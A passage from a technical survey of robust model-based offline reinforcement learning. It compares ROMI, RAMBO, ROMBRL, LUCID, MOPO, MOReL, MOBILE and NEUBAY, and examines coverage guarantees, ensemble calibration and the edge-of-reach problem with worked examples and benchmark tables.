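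The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The full method is the only one of the three that adjusts λ during training, so the gain may come from a better λ rather than from anticipation. Testing alternating updates with an adjustable λ would have separated the two effects. RAMBO did better on this dataset without its adversary (86.9 against 76.8), so a fixed λ that is too pessimistic could also explain part of the gap.

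ROMBRL's average scores are higher than RAMBO's with and without added noise in the simulator, but the two methods differ in several other ways. For instance, Chen and colleagues present retraining as an alternative to an ensemble, and their algorithm starts from a single best-fitting model. They also found that the best ε depends on the size of the disturbances at deployment, which can't be determined from the dataset.

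### ROMI: lowering the value without the model gradient

Qiao and colleagues keep the ensemble but drop the model gradient. Their method, ROMI, constructs a pessimistic target for each recorded transition. It takes the recorded next state, samples ten states within a distance ξ of it, and finds the lowest value that the critic gives to any of them. A loss then measures how far the model is from this target:

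(expected V(s′) under the model − lowest V among the sampled states)²

If the recorded next state is 10 and each unit is worth 1, the lowest possible target is 9.9 when ξ is 0.1 and 9 when ξ is 1. The target is bounded by the critic's values near a state that the real system reached, so it can't fall without limit unless those values do.

Qiao and colleagues derive this target from an uncertainty set based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They state that the worst case over the set equals the average of the lowest values within ξ of each next state. This holds if no next state can move further than ξ. But their definition limits only the average distance, so an adversary could leave one next state alone and move an equally likely one by 2ξ, perhaps past a sharp drop in value. The target that ROMI uses is therefore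 less pessimistic than the worst case over their set.

Another weakness of the loss is that any next state with the right value satisfies it, even a physically absurd one. ROMI therefore trains the networks only on the likelihood of recorded transitions and uses the value loss only indirectly, through a separate small network that gives each transition a weight between 0.5 and 2. A transition's weight rises if fitting it more closely would also bring the model nearer to its pessimistic targets. In tests on two datasets, training on the value loss alone led to larger prediction errors and lower scores.

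ROMI scored 954 in total on the 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 804 for RAMBO in the same codebase. It won on 11 and tied on the other. On NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower datasets, it beat RAMBO on all nine, with a total of 472 against 383. Each training epoch took about a fifth to a third longer. On two datasets, Qiao and colleagues varied ξ from 0.01 to 10 and saw no exploding gradients or severe underestimation.

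However, ROMI still needs tuning, because ξ was chosen for each dataset by its performance. The chosen values were 0.01 for all four walker datasets and between 0.1 and 1 for the hopper datasets. Similarly, RAMBO's adversary improved results on the hopper and worsened them on the walker. The useful amount of pessimism therefore seems to depend more on the robot than on the method.

### What retraining can reach, and how it fails

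The table compares the three methods with an adversary that picks the worst member of a fixed ensemble.

| Method | Limit on the adversary | Predictions it can reach | Main way training fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst fixed member | The list of networks | Those the members already make | One bad network or critic error sets the target |
| RAMBO | A fixed λ | Almost any, where data are absent | Values collapse if λ is too high |
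| ROMBRL | An average KL budget, ε | Almost any, where data are absent | Poor estimates of the model's response |
| ROMI | Weights from 0.5 to 2 | Those from refitting the data with a different emphasis | Pessimism may not carry over to unfamiliar states |

The main advantage of RAMBO and ROMBRL over a fixed ensemble is that they can guard against errors that all the members share. For example, if five networks all predict that a robot keeps its footing on a wet floor that the data don't cover, RAMBO and ROMBRL can retrain them until they predict that it slips. But away from the data, the two methods' losses don't require predictions to be physically possible. The retrained models might predict that the robot falls on a dry floor after any unfamiliar movement, and the policy would then avoid safe movements.

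ROMI's adversary has much less freedom. In a deterministic system, a network flexible enough to fit every recorded transition would make the same predictions on the data however those transitions were weighted. Reweighting can change a model only where the model fits the data imperfectly or has to generalise. This limit probably helps to explain ROMI's stability and its low risk of excessive caution.

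None of the three methods is well suited to a change that affects familiar situations, such as a heavy payload. When there is little noise, even a small shift in the predictions produces a very large KL divergence. If a network predicts a next state with a standard deviation of 0.01, moving the mean by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 50. A payload that shifted every next state by this amount would exceed any reasonable budget ε, and RAMBO's likelihood term penalises the shift just as heavily. ROMI's distance for this shift is only 0.1, so its pessimistic targets can allow for it. But its networks train only on transitions recorded without the payload, so they can't reproduce the shift throughout the data.

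## Whether the set contains the system that produced the data

The worst-case return an adversary finds is a valid lower bound on the policy's real return only if the uncertainty set contains the true dynamics. In this section, the true dynamics are those of the system that produced the data, so the only mismatch is estimation error. One set comes with a proof that it contains the true dynamics, but it is much larger than a handful of fitted networks.

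### A set with a guarantee

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, start from a class M of candidate models and n recorded transitions. They find the model P̂ that makes the transitions most probable, then keep every model in M whose squared total variation distance from P̂, averaged over the recorded states and actions, is at most ξ. RAMBO's uncertainty set has the same form, but Uehara and Sun also derive the limit ξ from theory. It is proportional to ln(c|M|/δ)/n, where |M| is the number of candidate models, c is a constant, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee that the set contains the true system fails.

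If the true dynamics P* are in this set, every policy's worst-case return over the set is at most its true return. This includes the policy that training later selects, because whether P* is in the set doesn't depend on the policy.

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest worst-case return. Uehara and Sun prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its true return falls short of that of any comparison policy by at most

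c₁ (1 − γ)⁻² √( C ln(c₂|M|/δ) / n )

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The concentrability coefficient C measures how well the data cover the comparison policy. For each model in the class, one takes the average squared total variation distance from P* over the states and actions that the comparison policy visits, and divides it by the same average over the data distribution. C is the largest such ratio. If a policy spends 20% of its time in a region with 2% of the data, and some candidate model is wrong only in that region, C is at least 10. If the region has no data at all, C is infinite and the bound is empty for that policy.

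C can be finite even where the comparison policy and the data do not overlap. Suppose an object's acceleration is proportional to the applied force, with one unknown coefficient, and the data contain only forces of 1 newton. A policy that always applies 3 newtons takes no action found in the data, but an error in the coefficient makes the predicted acceleration only three times as wrong at 3 newtons as at 1. The squared error is 9 times as large, so C is about 9. Neural networks lack this simple structure, and C is much harder to determine for them.

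The guarantee therefore only requires the data to cover one good policy, not every possible behaviour, and π̂ will then do nearly as well as that policy. But the bound is loose for long horizons. With the constants set to 1, a million candidate models, δ at 0.05, γ at 0.99 and C at 1, the bound falls below 100, the highest possible return, only after about 170,000 transitions, and reaches 10 after about 17 million.

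### Where the proof needs the truth

The proof splits the shortfall of π̂ into three parts:

- the comparison policy's true return minus its worst-case return
- the comparison policy's worst-case return minus that of π̂
- the worst-case return of π̂ minus its true return

The middle part is never positive, because π̂ has the highest worst-case return of all policies. The last part is never positive if P* is in the set. That leaves only the difference between the comparison policy's return under P* and its worst-case return over the set. This difference is small because the models in the set and P* are all close to P̂, and therefore close to each other.

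If the set does not contain the true system, the last part of the shortfall, which is the worst-case return of π̂ minus its true return, can be large. For example, if π̂ has a worst-case return of 80 and a true return of 50, this part is 30. Training makes a large gap more likely because it selects policies with a high worst-case return, and so favours those whose return every model in the set overestimates.

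Uehara and Sun ensure coverage by assuming that the true dynamics P* belong to the model class M. With enough data, the best-fitting model is then close to P*, so P* lies within ξ of it. They acknowledge that researchers usually consider this assumption stronger than its counterpart for model-free methods. The assumption fails if, for example, every network in M smooths out the abrupt change in motion when a foot strikes the ground.

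More data can't fix such a violation and may make it worse. Suppose the best network in the class has an average squared distance of 0.01 from the truth on the recorded states and actions. The limit ξ shrinks in proportion to 1/n and, with the constants and class size used above, drops below 0.01 after about 1,700 transitions. From then on, the set excludes the true dynamics, because they are further from the best-fitting network than ξ allows, and it keeps shrinking around the wrong model.

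### ROMBRL's objection and its radii

Chen and colleagues use the same three-part argument for ROMBRL, with KL divergence in place of total variation distance. In a footnote, they call two lemmas in Uehara and Sun's appendix incorrect but give no reason there.

The lemmas apply to a second version of the method, whose set contains only models with a log-likelihood close enough to the best one. One lemma shows that P* is in this set with high probability. The proof divides the probability that a candidate model assigns to each recorded next state by the probability that P* assigns to it. When P* generates the data, this ratio has a mean of at most 1, and so does the product of the ratios over all n transitions. The product therefore exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, so any fixed model is unlikely to fit the data much better than P* does. Extending this bound to every model in a finite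 class adds a term that depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

This reasoning is sound. For infinite classes, Uehara and Sun replace the models with a finite collection of upper bounds, each with total probability at most 1 + 1/n, which raises the mean of the product to at most e. The printed proofs contain small errors in notation and constants, but the same steps seem to give both lemmas up to a constant. The first version of the method, with the total variation limit, uses neither lemma.

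ROMBRL's own bound shrinks more slowly than Uehara and Sun's as the dataset grows. It is proportional to the inverse fourth root of the number of transitions, because Chen and colleagues use a cruder estimate of the difference between averages over the dataset and averages over the distribution it was drawn from. Halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data, compared with four times for Uehara and Sun's.

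The main theorem for ROMBRL simply assumes that P* is in the set. Two further theorems say how large the KL budget ε must be for this to hold. When there are finitely many states and actions, the truth is in the set with probability at least 1 − δ/2 if

ε = (m/N) log[ 2C₁ q (C₀ n_max/q)^(q/2) m/δ ]

Here N is the number of transitions, m is the number of distinct state-action pairs among them, n_max is the largest number of transitions at any one pair, and q is the number of possible outcomes. The constants C₀ and C₁ are about 3.20 and 2.93. The theorem also requires q to be at least 3 and not much larger than the number of transitions at each pair.

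With 100 state-action pairs, 10 possible outcomes, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 transitions per pair, ε is about 0.04. With only 10 transitions per pair, ε is about 1.7. If the nominal model gives one outcome probability 1 at every pair, the adversary can move 4% of the probability at each pair to the worst outcome in the first case and 81% in the second. A set with a 95% guarantee can therefore be almost useless when data are scarce.

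For Gaussian models of continuous systems, the required ε is of the order of

(m d²/N) log(m d/δ)

where d is the number of state variables. This result holds as the number of transitions at every recorded pair goes to infinity. A robot with continuous states almost never returns to exactly the same state and action, so each pair typically has one transition, m equals N, and the factor m/N doesn't shrink as data accumulate. The proof also fits a separate Gaussian at each pair. With one transition, that Gaussian has a variance of zero and an infinite KL divergence from the truth. A neural network avoids this by sharing parameters across states, but then the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the robot tasks, ε is a setting to be tuned, with no known probability of coverage.

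### Why five fitted networks are not this set

Uehara and Sun's set contains every model in the class that fits the data well enough, while an ensemble contains only a few models produced by training. If all of them belong to the larger set, the lowest return across the ensemble can't be below the lowest return across the whole set, and it is usually higher. The lower bound that held for the whole set can therefore fail for the ensemble.

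A set that contains the true parameters can give a worst-case return far below the lower bound needed for a single policy. Suppose the dynamics have 100 unknown parameters, the data leave an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and a policy's return depends on only one of them, falling by 1 for each unit increase. A ball that contains the true parameters with 95% probability has a radius of about 11.2, so the worst case in the ball is 11.2 below the policy's return at the centre. A 95% lower bound for this policy alone needs to be only 1.64 below the return at the centre. For five networks drawn from the same distribution, the lowest return is on average 1.16 below the return at the centre.

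The ensemble is thus too optimistic even for one policy chosen in advance, while the ball is far more pessimistic than such a policy requires. The ball's extra margin covers errors in every direction, which protects a policy chosen after the designer builds the set.

Because the worst case may lie between the models on a finite list, Kim and Sreenath gave RAPO an adversary that reweights next states instead of picking one model. The adversary can produce any mixture of the simulated next states that its budget allows, but not a next state that none of the simulators predicts. RAPO's simulators are deterministic, so, as with the 10 kg and 30 kg objects earlier, no weights will reproduce the motion of a mass in between. Their claim that robustness extends beyond the sampled simulators is true of mixtures but not of these intermediate motions.

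### What happens as the ensemble grows

Kim and Sreenath also prove that RAPO's finite ensemble approximates an infinite one, with an error that shrinks as K^(−1/2), where K is the number of simulators. Going from 8 to 32 simulators would halve the error. The proof needs four conditions:

- The simulators are independent draws from the designer's prior distribution over physical parameters.
- The scores that determine their weights are bounded.
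- The strength of the reweighting, β, stays within a fixed range above zero.
- The scores keep some minimum variance after reweighting.

The limit on β matters because the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the product of the largest β and the range of the scores. If that product is 5, the constant contains a factor of about 150. The limit also excludes the hard minimum, which corresponds to an infinite β and never converges for normally distributed scores.

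One step in the printed proof gives a slower rate than the one stated. It bounds the error in the best β by the square root of a quantity that shrinks as K^(−1/2), so the bound shrinks only as K^(−1/4). The result for the robust value doesn't depend on this step.

More importantly, as the ensemble grows, it converges to the reweighted objective over the prior, whether or not the prior resembles the real system. If the prior covers only masses from 19 to 22 kg, a thousand simulators describe that range very well but give no information about how the system behaves at 34 kg.

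For learned networks, the counterpart of the prior would be the distribution of networks that training produces from one dataset with different random seeds. Training more networks gives a more precise estimate of that distribution but doesn't change it. If every run makes the same mistake in predicting what happens when a foot strikes the ground, an infinite ensemble will make it too.

### One chance in six

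There is an ideal case in which even a small ensemble has a known probability of coverage. Suppose that the true dynamics and the K members are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution stays the same if any of them trade places. Take a policy that the designer fixed without looking at the members, and compare its K + 1 returns. If there are no ties, each is equally likely to be the lowest, so the truth is worse than every member with probability

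1/(K + 1)

For five members, this is 1 in 6. It holds for any distribution of returns.

| Members | Truth below all members | Truth below the second-lowest member |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 33% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 19 | 5% | 10% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |

Even in this ideal case, a fixed list needs 19 members for 95% coverage. A rectangular set built from the same members covers the truth at least as often, because an adversary that can switch between members can lower the return at least as far as one that can't.

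In the ideal case, most failures are moderate in size. If the returns follow a normal distribution and the true system's return is below those of all five members, it is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the lowest one.

Exchangeability would hold exactly if the members were independent draws from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of possible dynamics given the data and a correct prior. Uehara and Sun study an algorithm that samples models from this posterior and improves the policy a little in each. It needs no explicit pessimism, but its guarantee is an average over all the systems possible under the prior, so it is weaker for any particular system. Networks trained from different random seeds are not draws from such a posterior, and their spread reflects the optimiser and the architecture as well as the data.

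### Shared errors

Each member's error in predicting a policy's return has a part that all the members share and a part specific to that member. In the exchangeable case with normal errors, the two parts have the same standard deviation, because the truth lies about as far from the centre of the members as each member does. Real ensembles may have a much larger shared part.

The next table gives the probability that the truth is worse than every member, assuming normally distributed errors and a policy fixed in advance. The first column is the standard deviation of the shared error divided by that of the individual errors.

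| Shared error relative to spread | 5 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | Almost 0% |
| 1 (exchangeable) | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | 29% | 11% |
| 3 | 35% | 20% |

If the shared error is three times the spread, an ensemble of 100 networks misses the true system more often than five exchangeable networks would. Adding members mostly provides information about the individual errors, which are the smaller part of the total error.

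In the Frozen Lake test of REAL, the three networks shared an error at least ten times as large as the differences between them. This error happened to be pessimistic, so the set still contained dynamics at least as bad as the true dynamics for a policy that risked falling into the hole.

### Choosing the policy after seeing the set

The 1 in 6 figure applies to a policy chosen independently of the members, but training selects the policy for its high returns under those same members. Suppose ten policies have the same true return, and each independently has a 1 in 6 chance that all five members overestimate its return. The robust objective selects the policy with the highest worst-case return, so if all five members overestimate the return of even one policy, the selected policy's worst-case return will be above its true return. The probability of this is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%.

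Real policies resemble each other, so their errors are correlated and ten policies may count as only two or three independent ones. Training, however, compares thousands of policies and moves towards those for which the members predict high returns. Taking the minimum of the members' predictions makes exploitation harder, because every member has to overestimate a policy's return, but it doesn't restore the 1 in 6 chance.

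Consistent with this account, Lu and colleagues found that in the cheetah task, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was lower on rollouts from policies that had learned to exploit the model than on ordinary datasets.

### Checking an ensemble against recorded transitions

An ensemble's width should be checked by testing its calibration, meaning whether events with a predicted probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time. A rank correlation can't show this. In a simple test, the designer draws one next state from each of five members for each held-out transition and looks at a single state variable. If the ensemble is calibrated, the recorded value and the five draws are exchangeable, so the recorded value should be below all five draws one time in six and above all five one time in six. If it falls outside their range half the time instead of a third, the ensemble is too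 narrow.

Because this test uses single steps, a small error shared by all members can go undetected and still ruin a long prediction. Suppose each step has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and every member's prediction is 0.05 too high. The share of recorded values below all five draws rises by only about one percentage point, which is hard to detect without thousands of transitions. Over 1,000 steps, if the errors add up, the bias reaches 50, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 32.

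A designer could test whole recorded trajectories instead of single transitions, by simulating the same actions in each ensemble member and comparing the simulated returns with the recorded ones. But a dataset contains far fewer trajectories than transitions, and the trajectories show only how the ensemble performs on the policies that collected the data.

### Widening the set by conformal prediction

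Conformal prediction replaces the assumption about models with the assumption that new transitions come from the same source as held-out ones. Suppose a designer has 99 held-out transitions and divides the ensemble's error on each by its disagreement. A new transition's ratio is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99 is at least 90%. If the 90th smallest ratio is 3, the designer allows errors of up to three times the disagreement. This works even if all the members share a bias, because the held-out errors include it.

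However, the 90% coverage is an average over the data. A set could reach it by covering 99% of the transitions in a region that contains 91% of them, and none elsewhere. It would then give no protection to a policy that spends its time where the other 9% lie.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that work from camera images. Its method, LUCID, uses one learned model instead of an ensemble. An encoder compresses the images into a latent state, which is a list of numbers, and a dynamics network predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state. The uncertainty set at each state and action contains all distributions within a fixed KL divergence of this prediction.

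To choose the radius of the ball, Seo and Bajcsy measure the KL divergence between each prediction and the encoder's distribution once the next image is available. Steps within a trajectory depend on each other, so treating them as separate examples would break the exchangeability assumption. LUCID therefore takes the largest divergence in each held-out trajectory and sets the radius to a high quantile of these maxima. With 1,000 trajectories and an accepted failure rate of 1%, the radius is the 991st smallest maximum. At least 99% of new trajectories from the same source should then stay within the radius at every step. If the 99% guarantee applied to single steps instead, 100 independent steps would all stay within the radius only 37% of the time.

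LUCID also limits how often the adversary may choose latent states that look unlike the training data. A large ball can contain latent states that don't correspond to any physical state, and the adversary would otherwise exploit them. A separate network scores how unusual each latent state is, and the same conformal procedure sets the threshold for that score.

Unlike the sets above, the ball has to contain the encoder's distribution after the outcome is known, so when the system is random, it must be large enough to include individual outcomes. The adversary can then choose the worst outcome at every step, even if it is rare in the data. This suits a safety filter, which has to prevent failures under any plausible disturbance, but it doesn't distinguish randomness in the system from lack of knowledge about it.

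### A test with known worst cases

Seo and Bajcsy tested LUCID on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must avoid a circle in the middle of its area. In one version, the steering direction flips at random, and in the other, a disturbance pushes the car sideways or along its path. They trained the model on images from 4,000 trajectories of 100 steps with random actions. Because they knew the true dynamics, they could compute which states were unsafe under the worst disturbance and compare them with those each method marked as unsafe.

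The last column of the table gives the failure rate when each method's filter corrected 1,000 action sequences. Without correction, half of these sequences would fail under the worst disturbance.

| Disturbance and method | Unsafe states missed | Safe states marked unsafe | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering flips, nominal model | 13.0% | 0.6% | 11.4% |
| Steering flips, worst of ten samples | 2.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
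| Steering flips, CVaR at 0.05 | 9.5% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Steering flips, LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Pushes, nominal model | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| Pushes, worst of ten samples | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
| Pushes, CVaR at 0.05 | 8.7% | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| Pushes, LUCID | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

LUCID had the lowest failure rate in both versions. Taking the worst of ten next states drawn from the learned model missed even fewer unsafe states, but it marked 16.2% of safe states as unsafe when the disturbance was a push. Taking a minimum over random draws is known to cause this kind of excess caution.

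LUCID's results don't directly measure whether its uncertainty set contains the system that produced the data. LUCID missed 4.6% and 6.6% of the unsafe states even though the radius of its uncertainty ball came with a 99% guarantee. These misses don't contradict the guarantee, which concerns the size of the ball. The safety filter also depends on a critic and on an adversary that searches the ball only approximately. In tests on a real robot arm, a filter trained with LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

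The guarantee also requires new trajectories to be exchangeable with the held-out ones. A policy trained against the set behaves differently from the one that collected the data, so it can lead the system to states where the model's errors exceed the radius. A designer with access to the real system can run the trained policy, record new trajectories and recompute the radius, but retraining against the new radius changes the policy again. In offline learning, the designer cannot collect new trajectories at all.

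## Using the same ensemble for penalties or averaging instead of a worst case

An ensemble can guide training without an adversary. Some methods lower the reward or end the rollout where the members disagree. Others assign each member a probability of being the correct model of the real system, then train a policy that does well on average or adapts to what it observes.

### How a penalty can replace the adversary

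Suppose that, for some state and action, the true dynamics lie within total variation distance u of the model. An adversary with the same limit can move at most a fraction u of the probability. The most harmful move takes it from the next states with the highest value to those with the lowest, which lowers the expected next value by at most u times the range of V. After discounting,

nominal backup − worst-case backup ≤ γ × (V_max − V_min) × u(s, a)

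Subtracting the right-hand side from the reward at every step therefore gives a policy a value no higher than its worst-case return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the range of V is at most 1/(1 − γ). With u at 0.02, the penalty per step is 0.18 when γ is 0.9 and 1.98 when γ is 0.99, which is almost twice the largest possible reward.

The penalty can be much larger than the harm an adversary could do. If values range from 0 to 100 and the model predicts a next state worth 10 with certainty, moving 10% of the probability to the worst state lowers the expected value by 1 before discounting, but the penalty is 10.

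*MOPO* uses a bound of this kind to prove that the trained policy's true return is at least that of any other policy, minus twice the total penalty the other policy would incur in the model. The penalty counts twice because the model may underestimate the other policy's return by up to that amount, and training then subtracts the penalty as well. If some policy has a true return of 80 and a total penalty of 5, the trained policy's true return is at least 70. The proof requires u to bound the model's error at every state and action, which is another form of the coverage condition.

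Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, derive a different penalty from a softer adversary. It may choose any next-state distribution p, but pays α times the KL divergence of p from the model. The lowest total it can reach is

−α log(average of exp(−V/α)) ≈ average of V − (variance of V)/(2α)

where the averages and the variance are over the model's next states. The left-hand side has the same form as the value that RAPO's second adversary computes. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be worth 12, 11 or 4. With α at 10, the adversary lowers the average of 9 by 0.67, and the variance penalty lowers it by 0.63. With α at 1, the adversary lowers it by 3.9 but the penalty by 6.3, to a value below all three. A variance penalty is thus a good substitute for a weak adversary, but it can be more pessimistic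 than the minimum when the designer wants a strong one.

### MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE

MOPO's implementation replaces u with the largest noise that any ensemble member predicts, multiplied by a tuned coefficient. The guarantee doesn't cover this version. MOPO still averaged 36.7 across 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, which trains in a similar ensemble without a penalty, and it scored higher than MBPO on all but one dataset.

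The penalty also lets the policy depart from the recorded behaviour. In one test, the data came from a simulated cheetah learning to run, and the rewards were then changed to favour jumping. MOPO's policy scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded trajectory and 2,971 for MBPO.

*MOReL* (2020) uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. It labels a state-action pair "unknown" if any two members' mean predictions differ by more than the threshold. In simulation, an unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave, and earns a reward of −κ. If halting is at least as bad as anything the real system could do, this amounts to a worst case over a rectangular set. The set contains only the nominal model at known pairs and all possible dynamics at unknown ones.

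A gradual penalty lets the policy pass through a few uncertain states and return to familiar ones. If a shortcut saves 10 points and passes through three uncertain states with a penalty of 1 each, a policy trained with MOPO takes it, while one trained with MOReL avoids it whenever those states are over the uncertainty threshold.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOReL's absorbing state but gives it a reward of zero. This penalizes the policy only where continuing would bring positive total reward. In a task with a negative reward at every step, entering the absorbing state would increase the return by stopping those negative rewards.

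Other recent work changes what the penalty measures. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for real robots and penalises epistemic uncertainty about the dynamics, whereas MOPO's implementation penalised predicted noise. Ni and colleagues list other methods that base the penalty on how rare a state-action pair is in the data, or on how far it is from its nearest neighbours there.

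MOBILE, a 2023 method, measures how much the ensemble members disagree about value. It computes a separate Bellman target from each member's prediction. The penalty is the standard deviation of these targets across members, according to Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Disagreement that doesn't affect the return therefore adds no penalty.

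This brings MOBILE close to taking the minimum. The three targets in the earlier example, 11.8, 10.9 and 4.6, have a mean of 9.1 and a standard deviation of 3.2, so subtracting 1.4 standard deviations from the mean gives the lowest target. But an unusually high target also raises the standard deviation, which increases the penalty. With targets of 10, 10 and 16, the same calculation gives 8, although no member predicts less than 10.

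### Failures that remain when the model is perfect

The argument for these penalties assumes that policies fail because the learned model is wrong. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and keeping the rest of the training program the same. The penalties of MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE are then all zero, because there is no model uncertainty and these simulated robots have no noise, so the three methods become identical. The table compares the D4RL scores of this single method with those of MOBILE using a learned model and of RAVL, which Sims and colleagues propose.

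| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | True dynamics, zero penalty | True dynamics, RAVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Cheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
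| Walker, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The walker results collapsed with a perfect model, which Sims and colleagues attribute to short rollouts. These methods simulate only a few steps from each recorded state, so the policy can reach some states only on the last step. The critic's values for these "edge-of-reach" states enter the targets for earlier states, but they are never corrected because the method never simulates an action from them. The policy then moves towards whichever of these states the critic overrates, and the backups spread the error to earlier states.

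Two further results support this explanation. On the medium-expert walker dataset, training with a learned model and no penalty pushed the critic's values above 10¹⁰. With γ at 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the learned model's rewards averaged about 4, the same as in the real simulator. In a small task where a point moves around a plane, Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training. This fixed the problem.

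RAVL trains an ensemble of critics, usually ten, and uses their lowest value estimate for each next state. The estimates tend to be similar for states the critics have trained on and to differ elsewhere, so the minimum is low for edge-of-reach states even when there is no uncertainty about the dynamics.

Sims and colleagues conclude that dynamics penalties work largely by accident, because disagreement tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. The correlations between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement of RAVL's critics are modest, from 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets. The experiment shows that training can fail without any model error, but not that model error is harmless. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks. In tests with camera images, they kept a dynamics penalty alongside RAVL because it improved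 the results.

The same problem affects worst-case training. If all five members match the true dynamics, they all give the same target, so choosing the worst member gives no protection in edge-of-reach states. Part of RRPI's gain over choosing a random member may therefore come from reducing overestimated critic values rather than from preparing the policy for bad dynamics. RRPI's cap on the critic would stop values from exploding, but they could still be much too high. A fairer ablation would compare choosing the worst member with choosing a random one, using RAVL's minimum over critics in both cases.

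Sims and colleagues expect RAMBO to fail too as models improve, but they don't include it in their comparison with true dynamics. Even when the starting model is perfect, RAMBO's adversary still makes next states with high critic values less likely. These could include the states at the edge whose values are overestimated. EPOpt avoids the problem by simulating whole episodes.

### Treating the members as hypotheses

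The main alternative to pessimism gives each member a weight wᵢ, the probability that it describes the real system, and maximises the average return:

max over π of Σᵢ wᵢ J(π, Pᵢ)

If the same member is right throughout an episode, the policy can learn which one it is from the observed transitions. After each transition, Bayes' rule multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member assigned to the observed next state, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the ensemble has two members, each with weight 0.5, and member A assigns a slip a probability of 0.9 while member B assigns it 0.1. Observing one slip raises A's weight to 0.9.

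Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, show that acting optimally in this sense means solving a problem with a hidden variable, the identity of the real system. The best policy therefore depends on every transition observed since deployment, not only on the current state. They also object that the performance of pessimistic methods is sensitive to the exact degree of pessimism.

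Models A, B and C show how adaptation can help. Suppose the agent now makes the same choice ten times in one system. The safe action always returns 6, and the risky one returns 10, 9 or 2, depending on which model is right. An adaptive policy tries the risky action once and switches to the safe one if it gets 2.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
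| Always risky | 100 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Try risky once, then adapt | 100 | 90 | 56 | 82 | 56 |

Adapting loses 4 points in the worst case and gains 22 on average. With more choices, the worst-case loss stays at 4 points while the average gain grows.

Worst-case training over a fixed list can also reward adaptation, as in the machine with two buttons. A rectangular set removes this benefit because the adversary can switch members at every step, so past observations don't help predict the next one. Methods that take a minimum inside every backup therefore lose adaptation as well as average performance.

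Planning with changing beliefs takes a lot of computation, because a planner has to consider what it might observe and how each observation would change its later choices. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) reduces this computation with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures by random simulation. The method samples models from the current beliefs, so it doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule repeatedly inside the search.

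*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this kind of search to offline learning. According to Ni and colleagues, the method uses the search to improve the policy during training and keeps an uncertainty penalty. It is therefore a compromise between averaging and pessimism. The algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues used in practice is also a compromise. It trains an ensemble of critics pessimistically and has no dynamics model.

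### Long rollouts without a penalty

Ni and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 networks and weights them equally. Each rollout uses a single network throughout, as in one variant of PETS. The policy is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, so it can adapt without explicitly computing how much weight each network should get.

Without pessimism, the critic's overestimates become a central problem, and NEUBAY limits them with long rollouts. After H simulated steps, the target multiplies the critic's estimate of all later rewards by γ^H. With γ at 0.99, this factor is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. The rest of the target comes from the model's predicted rewards, so longer rollouts require the model to stay accurate for more steps.

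NEUBAY ends a rollout when the members disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. MOReL also stops at a threshold, but it assigns a bad outcome to what would follow, whereas NEUBAY uses the critic's estimate. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, the average score on 12 D4RL robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The critic also overestimated values at the lower threshold, which fits the edge-of-reach explanation.

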